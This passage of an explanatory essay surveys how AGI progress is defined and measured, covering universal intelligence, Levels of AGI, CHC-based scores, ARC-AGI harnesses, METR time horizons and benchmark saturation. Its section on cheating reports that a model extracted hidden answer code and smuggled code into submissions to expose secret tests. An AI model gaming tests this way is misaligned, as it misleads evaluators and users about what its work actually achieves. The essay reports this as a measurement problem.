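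Cyc fits his argument almost perfectly. Lenat's team spent decades writing down common sense, and language models then learned far more of it from text people had written for other purposes.

The success of hybrids looks like a counterexample. ITPro's *‘AI tools are now able to transcend their initial training’* describes an experiment with GPT-5 and Idris, an obscure programming language the researchers didn't know. GPT-5 alone solved 39% of a set of exercises, and manuals and reference guides raised this to about 60%. When the researchers gave it error messages from the compiler, the program that checks and translates code, and allowed up to 20 attempts to fix each error, it solved 96%. In *Neurosymbolic Discovery of Algebraic Graph Constructions* (2026), a language-model agent proposed algebraic recipes for 100 highly symmetrical networks of points and lines, and an exact checker tested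 each proposal. The agent found a valid recipe for every network.

But these systems rely on human knowledge in a limited way. The Idris compiler can detect an error without containing a method for solving the exercise. People built in the test for a right answer, and a learned model searched for one. AlphaZero also had the rules of chess built in, and Sutton counts computer chess and Go among his best examples. He warns instead against building in people's ideas of how to play.

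Geometry offers a harder test, because AlphaGeometry2, which together with AlphaProof earned a silver-medal score at the 2024 Mathematical Olympiad, had more of its reasoning built in. Its language model translates problems into a formal language made for geometry, according to *Symbolic Neural Generation with Applications to Lead Discovery in Drug Design* (2025), and a hand-designed program works out what follows from them. A year later, experimental language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores by writing their proofs in ordinary language, without a formal checker. The problems were different and the newer models probably used much more compute, but Sutton predicted that methods using more compute would win.

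Proof checkers are still valuable because a fluent proof can be wrong. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes how the start-up Resolution had agents translate the proof of a major theorem in geometry into Lean, a language in which a program can verify every step. A researcher first worked with agents on a 112-page plan. The agents then produced about 600,000 lines in roughly a week, at an estimated cost of $135,000. Few people would read that much code, but because Lean verifies the proof, human reviewers only have to check that the theorem and its definitions are stated correctly.

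The method is limited by what people can specify exactly. It suits maths and software well, but a compiler can't check whether a hospital manager's plan is wrong. Even in software, the Kempner Institute's *Formal Disco* (2026) notes that language models still struggle with languages designed for formal verification, because people have written relatively few verified programs for them to learn from.

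Sutton's lesson also leaves room for useful design. Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that let it keep its earlier reasoning, and Soar's designers have worked on problems like memory for 40 years. Sutton's own OaK has many designed components. These designs help a system remember, search or learn without supplying facts about the world. Designs that depend on people to supply those facts have a much worse record. Ndea and Unreasonable Labs are pursuing something in between, and the convincing result would be a problem that their systems can solve but a language model with the same tools and compute cannot.

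## How can general intelligence be defined so that it can be scored?

Results on one kind of puzzle or with one robot arm are poor evidence of the general intelligence that every programme described so far claims to be approaching. To compare programmes, researchers need a definition that yields a score. Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", has co-written three: a formula in 2007, a grid of levels in 2023 and a testing plan in 2026. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, led work on a rival definition in 2025, the only one of the four with published numerical scores for large language models.

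### Universal intelligence

Legg worked out the formula with Marcus Hutter, his doctoral supervisor. They had collected dozens of informal definitions of intelligence and thought that most of them amounted to the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They put this into mathematics:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ, which is any situation a computer program could simulate, such as a maze or a chess opponent. The agent π acts, and the environment returns observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so the factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. An environment with a 20-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of one with a 30-bit program.

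The weights keep the sum finite even though there are infinitely many environments. They also favour agents that try simple explanations first, which is roughly how scientists choose between theories. A narrow agent such as Deep Blue would still score almost nothing, because it could earn reward only at chess, which is a tiny part of the sum.

Nobody can compute the score, because there is no general way to compute K. Suppose a researcher has a 500-bit program for some environment. To find out whether a shorter one exists, she would have to run all the shorter programs and watch what they do. Some of them never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine which ones. She can lower her estimate of K whenever she finds a shorter program, but she can't in general be sure she has found the shortest.

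K also depends on the programming language, which the formula doesn't specify. A game that takes a few bits to describe in one language may take thousands in another. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a contrived choice of language can bring the score of any agent a computer could run close to the maximum.

In 2011, Legg and Joel Veness built a rough, computable version of universal intelligence that tested simple learning agents on randomly generated programs. It was useful for comparing algorithms. But nobody knows what a person would score on universal intelligence, so the measure could not show whether a machine had reached AGI.

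### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind, instead compares systems with people, sorting them by performance and by generality. The examples in the table come from that paper.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
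| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | The image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

The comparison group is adults who have the relevant skill. A system's English prose, for example, is compared with the writing of people who are fluent and literate in English. A system reaches a general level only if it meets the standard on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

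The grid usefully separates performance from generality, which people often confuse. AlphaFold is superhuman but not at all general, while the ChatGPT of 2023 could do a fairly wide range of tasks, though not very well. But Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks or fix what share of them counts as "most", so two people could agree about everything GPT-6 Astra can do and still disagree about whether it is a Competent AGI.

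### Ten abilities from intelligence testing

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, the model behind most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many different tests and looking for scores that rise and fall together. If people who do well at one kind of puzzle usually do well at another, the two puzzles probably draw on the same ability.

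One standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch, and built their ten from the rest. Each of the ten is worth 10 points out of 100.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
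| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Evaluate an integral | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; answer without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
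| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms match | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly pick the larger of two numbers | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored only three out of ten for speed because it was slow at or failed the other seven tests, which involve things like reaction time and moving a mouse pointer. Its most serious gap is memory storage. GPT-5 was trained on more text than any human has read, but it could not reliably retain what a user had told it the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia.

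The list stops a developer from claiming generality on the basis of a few favourable tests, because psychologists settled the main categories before anyone argued about AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with this, but notes that adapting the tests and choosing the weights still take judgement. Some of the weights look odd. Planning is worth one point, the same as handling a mouse pointer, and rhythm and musical judgement together are worth as much as calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable.

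A score of 100 is also harder to reach than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. It requires mastery of everything on the list, and many college graduates would lose points on calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues did not report how a sample of real people would score on the whole battery, so GPT-5's score of 57% does not mean that it was 57% as capable as an ordinary person. They published a specification of tasks rather than a fixed exam, and they expect people to do their own grading and sometimes disagree. This should help the definition outlast any one set of questions, but it makes small differences in score hard to trust.

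### DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues, again including Legg, proposed a stricter procedure. They also divide cognition into ten parts, but draw on neuroscience and experimental psychology as well as intelligence testing. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these faculties.

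The procedure has three stages. Researchers first test a system on many tasks for each faculty, using private questions. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of the sample that the system beats on each faculty and plot the ten results as a profile. An independent party should audit the tasks and the results, which is sensible because the company proposing the test also intends to have its own systems take it.

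This baseline is quite different from the one in *Levels of AGI*. Most adults can't program, so a weak coding model might beat the median of a representative sample and still lose to nearly every working programmer. "Better than half of people" is therefore a much easier standard in some fields under the newer plan. Meeting it in all ten faculties is harder than it sounds, though, because few people are above the median in everything. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. They are correlated in people, so the true share would be larger, but a system that met the standard in all ten would still be more evenly capable than most of the people in the sample.

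Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with three invented profiles and score no real model. They found too few good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and Google launched a public competition to design more. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) shows what such tests can look like. In one of its tests, a model can answer a question, ask for a hint or decline. An unaided answer earns full credit if correct and nothing if wrong, a correct answer after a hint earns half, and declining earns a quarter. To score well, the model has to estimate its chance of being right accurately. If that chance is 20%, for example, it should decline rather than answer unaided.

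Nobody seems to have published a full set of scores for a 2026 model under either scheme. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, uses the original figures. Those scores are out of date, and GPT-5's were not the best it could have achieved, because it was tested in a mode that sets thinking time automatically.

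DeepMind put a different test, Humanity's First Exam, online on November 24 (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). It checks whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time. The test covers 20 basic capabilities, such as counting and following directions, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The results are useful evidence about reliability, but they can't fill in the ten-faculty profile.

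### Fifty-seven per cent or zero

The total of 57% comes from adding GPT-5's ten scores and dividing by the maximum total. This arithmetic mean lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. The geometric mean instead multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. One of GPT-5's scores is zero, so its geometric mean is 0%, whereas its arithmetic mean puts it more than halfway to AGI.

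Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that strengths should not cancel out weaknesses so easily, because a general system needs adequate ability everywhere. He uses the generalised mean, in which a number *p* sets how harshly to treat an uneven profile:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ)/10)^(1/p)

When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more. As *p* falls further, the mean approaches the lowest of the ten scores. Fourati averages Mₚ over every *p* from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7% and GPT-5 a score of 24%.

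Fourati's calculation can't use scores of zero when *p* is negative, as it is for half the range, because that would mean dividing by zero. He therefore replaces each zero with one millionth, which is why he reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 when the true value is zero. With one billionth, it would be about 8%.

The averaged measure is less sensitive to the choice of tiny number but extremely sensitive to differences between real scores near zero. The table shows what would happen if GPT-5 had scored 1% on memory storage instead of 0%, with its other nine scores unchanged and no artificial floor.

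| Way of combining the scores | Memory storage at 0% | Memory storage at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (*p* = 1) | 57% | 57% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 49% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0% | 39% |
| *p* = −0.5 | 0% | 20% |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0% | 9% |
| Average over *p* from −1 to 1 | 22% | 36% |

Remembering one thing in a hundred would raise the overall result by 14 percentage points. A lenient grade on a single question could produce that increase, but it would hardly mean that the model was that much closer to AGI. Fourati supports his measure by pointing out that 24% is close to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on a hard reasoning benchmark. But percentages on different tests have no common unit, so the resemblance may well be a coincidence.

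He is still right about the underlying problem, and Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They warn that a system could score 90% overall with no long-term memory and be severely limited in practice. Henry Molaison's case shows why no single average is an adequate score. After brain surgery in 1953, he could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events, but he still scored above average on intelligence tests. A geometric mean would put his general intelligence near zero, which is absurd. An arithmetic mean would fall only slightly, although he needed care for the rest of his life.

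The best way to combine the scores depends on the work. An average is a fair guide if a job consists of separate tasks that each use one ability, but if each task needs all the abilities at once, the weakest one limits performance. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total, while DeepMind's plan does not include a total.

### Do human categories fit machines?

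Human intelligence tests work partly because human abilities are correlated. People with good vocabularies are usually better than average at puzzles too, so a short test can tell us a lot about abilities it doesn't measure. GPT-5 scored 10 out of 10 for maths and zero for storing memories. When abilities are that uneven, success on the tested ones is weak evidence about the untested ones. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes the related point that doing well in ten areas is not the same as coping with new conditions.

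Larger models tend to be better at many things at once, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies that found strong correlations between models' abilities and the compute used in pretraining. But those correlations compare one model with another, so a single model's abilities can still be uneven.

The choice of human categories affects the score most in the case of memory. Hendrycks and colleagues treat working memory, storage and retrieval as three of their ten abilities, so memory makes up 30% of the total. Burnell and colleagues treat memory as one faculty. They think the division between short-term and long-term memory describes the human brain and may not apply to machines, so they would measure how much a system can keep track of, how accurately and for how long. If GPT-5's three memory scores were averaged into one and the other seven stayed the same, the same model's total would rise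 from 57% to about 65%.

Machines also have abilities that fit neither list. A language model takes in text directly, without seeing the letters, and some systems sense distance with lasers. Burnell and colleagues expect to revise their categories as more such abilities appear.

A good reply to these objections is that AGI is by definition a comparison with people, so a list of human abilities is the right place to start, even if it describes the inside of a machine badly. A system that can't learn from yesterday's conversation fails to match a human in that respect, whatever engineers call the missing part. This reply justifies checking every human ability, but not using any particular number of categories or weighting them equally.

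### With tools or without

An assistant that saves a user's grocery list to a file and looks it up the next day would pass the memory test without any change to its parameters. Whether it has remembered the list depends on whether the file counts as part of the system.

Hendrycks and colleagues are suspicious of workarounds that hide a model's weaknesses, which they call "capability contortions". A search engine can hide a model's tendency to invent facts. A long context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once, can stand in for long-term memory if the developer loads in everything relevant, such as an entire codebase. They object that using the context window this way is expensive, can overwhelm the model's attention and fails when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience. They would prefer a memory module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as it learns.

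Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and people use the complete product. A result for the bare model would be a poor guide to what that product can do. They admit the awkward consequence that a model would become more intelligent whenever someone wrote better software around it, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 shows how much this surrounding software, or harness, can affect a result.

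Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz tests its searching. Burnell and colleagues' remedy is to give the human sample the same tools, which keeps the comparison fair, but the quiz still doesn't test memory. It makes sense to run the test both with and without tools. The result with tools better predicts what a customer will get, and the result without them helps a researcher find what the system lacks. People can then check the objection to context windows by giving the assistant a month of work and seeing whether its notes are good enough.

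### Cognition or economic output

OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence by whether a system outperforms people at most economically valuable work, rather than by its mental abilities. This definition is attractive because work is what most people want to know about, and because it tests many abilities together, along with reliability, which a one-off quiz can miss. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) distinguishes what a system can think from what it can reliably do. Its scale for what a system can reliably do includes economic throughput, tool use and the ability to revise itself.

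Hendrycks and colleagues reply that economic value differs from general intelligence. The iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent, so a narrow product could also have met the profit threshold that OpenAI and Microsoft once used for AGI. They prefer separate names for other strategically important kinds of AI. "Replacement AI" would do almost every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. "Recursive AI" would carry out all AI research without people. Some of these could arrive before or after AGI, so a government worried about unemployment should not treat the AGI score as its warning signal.

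The iPhone is a strong objection to counting profits, but a weaker one to OpenAI's wording, because an iPhone can't do most jobs. A test that gave systems a broad sample of real paid tasks and compared the results with those of professionals would measure ability, and the scores would not depend on prices, laws or how quickly companies adopt new technology. However, the test wouldn't show why a system failed. If an agent writes a poor market report, the cause might be bad planning, a misread chart or a forgotten instruction, and each needs a different fix.

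Cognitive tests could help to find the cause if researchers knew how abilities relate to jobs. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) tries to establish that relationship. The researchers began with 18 capabilities from cognitive science and had two language models rate how much each test question demanded of each one. The models could not agree reliably about "attention and inhibitory control" or "prospective memory" (remembering to do something later), so the researchers dropped both. The final set had eight dimensions. Disagreement between two language models is limited evidence about psychology, but attention is one of DeepMind's ten faculties, and it will be hard to score if raters can't agree on when a task requires it.

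Burnell and colleagues want both kinds of test. They expect a system that plans badly to struggle with long projects, and one that misreads people to struggle with work that involves complicated social interactions. They also acknowledge that researchers have yet to show how closely a score on any of the ten faculties predicts performance at real work.

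## What do benchmarks and task measurements show about progress?

Scores on the best-known AI tests have risen very fast since 2024, but the rise is hard to interpret. Neither cognitive scheme has up-to-date scores, so most claims about progress rest on three other measures. ARC-AGI tests how efficiently a system learns an unfamiliar puzzle or game. METR's time horizon measures how long a software task a system can complete. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

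### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet set out the idea behind ARC-AGI in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data. AlphaZero plays chess better than any person, but it needed 44 million games to reach that level. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its experience and built-in knowledge into new skills. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* accordingly defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

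The first two versions of ARC-AGI consist of puzzles with small coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a grid before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is an invented puzzle in the same style. Letters are colours, dots are empty cells, and slashes separate the top, middle and bottom rows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | · R · / · · · / B · · | · · · / · · · / B R · |
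| Example 2 | · · G / Y · · / · · · | · · · / · · · / Y · G |
| Test | R · · / · · B / R · · | ? |

The rule "move every coloured square to the bottom row" fits both examples, but in the test it would put two red squares in the same cell. Someone who sees the squares as solid objects that fall will stack them, which gives · · · / R · · / R · B. The real puzzles assume only basic knowledge of this kind, so a system can't succeed by having read more than a person.

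Version 2 has the same format but harder rules. Alberto recalls in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that it seemed far more difficult than version 1 in early 2025, but models now score above 90% on both. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on version 1 and 90.4% on version 2.

### One model, two scores

Version 3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with 135 game-like environments that come without instructions. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is (human actions ÷ system's actions)², capped at 1. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A score of 30% could therefore mean a system solved a few levels efficiently or many levels inefficiently.

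The best model scored 0.37% at launch. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in the summer, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. These scores all come from ARC Prize's Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes.

Astra scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. The extra memory helped more than extra thinking. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Adapter, well above its best score at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

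OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's test of GPT-5.6 Sol with retained reasoning and condensed context. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that these settings raised the score from 7.8% to 38.3%. Chollet replied that general settings available to every customer are fair, but that a harness designed for the benchmark is not. An experiment with Duke University supports his distinction. With a hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game but 0% on an unfamiliar one, so the harness had supplied a strategy that worked only for the first game.

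By Chollet's rule, the 99.9% is a legitimate result for Astra as a product. Many reports mistakenly compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own launch coverage did too. Astra scored eight times as high as Sol in the Standard harness, but only about 2.6 times as high when both models kept their reasoning, in similar though not identical setups. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, claims 99.95% for Opus 5 with its own harness. If that claim holds up, much of Astra's apparent lead over Opus 5 comes from software around the models.

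Astra also used actions efficiently. In the Adapter at maximum effort, it beat the median human on 96% of levels and took about half as many actions on average. The median is a fairly easy standard compared with the launch baseline, which The Decoder had described as the second-best of ten first-time players. More importantly, the count includes only actions taken during the game, while Chollet's definition also takes account of a system's prior experience. Astra's training involved far more text than anyone could read. The result shows that Astra learns a new game quickly, but not that it learned to do so as efficiently as a person.

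Some of the improvement may also come from practice with the format. Anthropic trained Opus 5 after the details of version 3 became public, and the model's gains were much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. It did very well on games with common mechanics, but scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on games that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, although he can't tell from the test what data Anthropic used. Because of this problem, Burnell and colleagues recommend testing each ability with tasks in several formats.

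### How METR calculates a time horizon

The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR estimates it in three steps:

1. Skilled people attempt a set of mostly software tasks, and METR pays them extra for speed or success. The length of each task is the geometric mean of the successful times, as emptysqua.re explains. For some tasks METR has to estimate the length instead.
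2. A model attempts every task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.

One way to write the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. For the curve to pass through both points, (27/289)^β must equal 0.25, so β is about 0.585. For an eight-hour (480-minute) task, (480/289)^0.585 is about 1.35, so the model's chance of completing it is 1/(1 + 1.35), or roughly 43%.

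On this curve, Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of almost five hours, would fail about 28% of one-hour tasks and complete more than 40% of tasks that take a full working day. People often misread the horizon as a strict limit, thinking the model can do anything shorter and nothing longer.

### The trend and the ceiling

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* collects time-horizon estimates for publicly released models. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, and estimates for recent models put the doubling time closer to four months.

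Equal multiples on this scale are not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the progress between GPT-4 and o1 less impressive than it looks on METR's chart, and the progress since o1 more impressive.

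By early 2026 the best models could complete so many of METR's tasks that their time horizons were hard to estimate. To estimate a horizon well, METR needs some tasks that a model usually completes and others that it usually doesn't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR could say only that the model's horizon was probably between 5 and 66 hours. The human times for long tasks were also uncertain. METR (2026) acknowledges that it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. In a March review of its assumptions, METR (2026) found that correcting errors in task lengths might reduce the best models' horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

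The trend seems more reliable than any single estimate. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not change the growth rate, but one that grows with task length would. For example, if METR gave the harder tasks to better programmers, the doubling time could be wrong. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

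### What to do about cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
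|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

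Counting cheating as failure seems the best rule, since a customer who asks for working code doesn't want a way around the tests. But it may underestimate Sol's ability, because the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if it had not found a shortcut. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models.

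### Longer tasks and judgement

METR published a new version of the measure on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a week means 40 hours, the horizon doubled 1.7 times between Opus 4.6 in February and Astra in September, or once every four months. The two suites therefore give similar rates, though the February figure was very uncertain.

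Models did much worse when a task required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one task in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These are only two tasks, but designing evaluations is part of METR's job, so its staff were well placed to judge. The result fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning on checkable answers carries over only partly to open-ended work.

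### Many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years at most. Early on almost every model fails it, and later almost every model passes, so it can't measure progress over a long period. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by linking easy and hard benchmarks through the models that have taken both. It uses a method from school testing called item response theory:

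expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* determines how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch AI estimates these values together, choosing those that best reproduce the known scores. A model does not need a score on every benchmark. The table shows two invented benchmarks, both with *a* = 0.2.

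| Model's capability | Easier benchmark (difficulty 140) | Harder benchmark (difficulty 160) |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 140 | 50% | 2% |
| 150 | 88% | 12% |
| 160 | 98% | 50% |

An improvement from 150 to 160 on the index counts as the same amount of progress as one from 130 to 140. It adds 38 points on the harder benchmark but only 10 on the easier one, where it might look like a slowdown.

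Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. The speed-up began a few months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, so the best public models have kept improving at roughly the faster rate, with no clear further acceleration.

METR's finding that Anthropic's rate of progress has roughly doubled is based on the company's internal version of the index. The Indian Express puts the speed-up at 1.9-fold, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The finding does not necessarily contradict the public trend, because the internal index covers one company and includes unreleased models that finished training as late as September or October.

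Combining benchmarks averages out some of their individual faults, but not the ones they share. If most of the benchmarks reward answers that a program can check, so does the index. It also reduces each model to a single capability score, even though models can be excellent at maths and poor at remembering. The points on the index have no natural meaning, so a gain of 15 points a year doesn't show how far away AGI is. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues use the index to measure capability in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), but accept that both it and METR's horizon have flaws. They also warn that systems could improve at the narrow tasks of optimising AI without improving as much at other valuable work.

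### Saturated, faulty and leaked tests

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems from Epoch AI, shows how quickly a hard test can become useless for comparing the best models. The top score on its hardest section, Tier 4, was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra. That is 42 of the section's 43 problems, so even a far better model could solve only one more. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best systems score this close to the maximum.

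Epoch AI corrected the test in the meantime. Its June 2026 version fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, across every tier. A wrong answer key causes correct answers to be marked wrong, so some of the apparent progress may come from the corrections. But they could hardly account for most of a rise from 5% to 98%.

SWE-bench Verified had more serious problems. Its questions come from real faults in open-source software. A model writes a code change to fix each fault, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the questions that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the benchmark's 500 questions, had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that some of the benchmark's questions were in leading models' training data. Bad tests make scores understate ability and leaked questions make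 them overstate it, and the two effects may not cancel out.

A private test reduces the risk of leaks. About 15% of METR's older task suite was public. When METR excluded those tasks, most models' 50% horizons barely changed, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%. METR traced the drop to high scores on a group of AI research tasks, which it thought were legitimate rather than the result of leaks. Excluding public tasks also removes some of the evidence about what a model can do, which matters more when a suite has few long tasks.

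### Passing a test and doing the job

Even a correct, unseen test may check only part of a job. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that when software maintainers reviewed code changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, they rejected half of them for reasons such as poor code quality and failure to follow the project's conventions. Some of the rejected changes might have needed only small revisions, and maintainers send back a lot of human code too. But the benchmark doesn't measure the work of reviewing and revising.

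METR lists several ways its tasks differ from ordinary work. A program scores the results, nobody else is involved, resources are rarely tight, and few tasks punish a mistake. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* builds much of its criticism on this list and concludes that the measure is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That goes too far, because a model that can complete a week-long programming task is more useful than one that fails after ten minutes, even if the task is artificially tidy. But Witkin is right that a 40-hour horizon doesn't mean a company can give a model a week of an employee's work.

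Records from real research support him on that point. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that such data shows capabilities far below those in METR's chart. He also argues that OpenAI's internal time horizon at an 80% success rate has grown much more slowly than forecasters expected.

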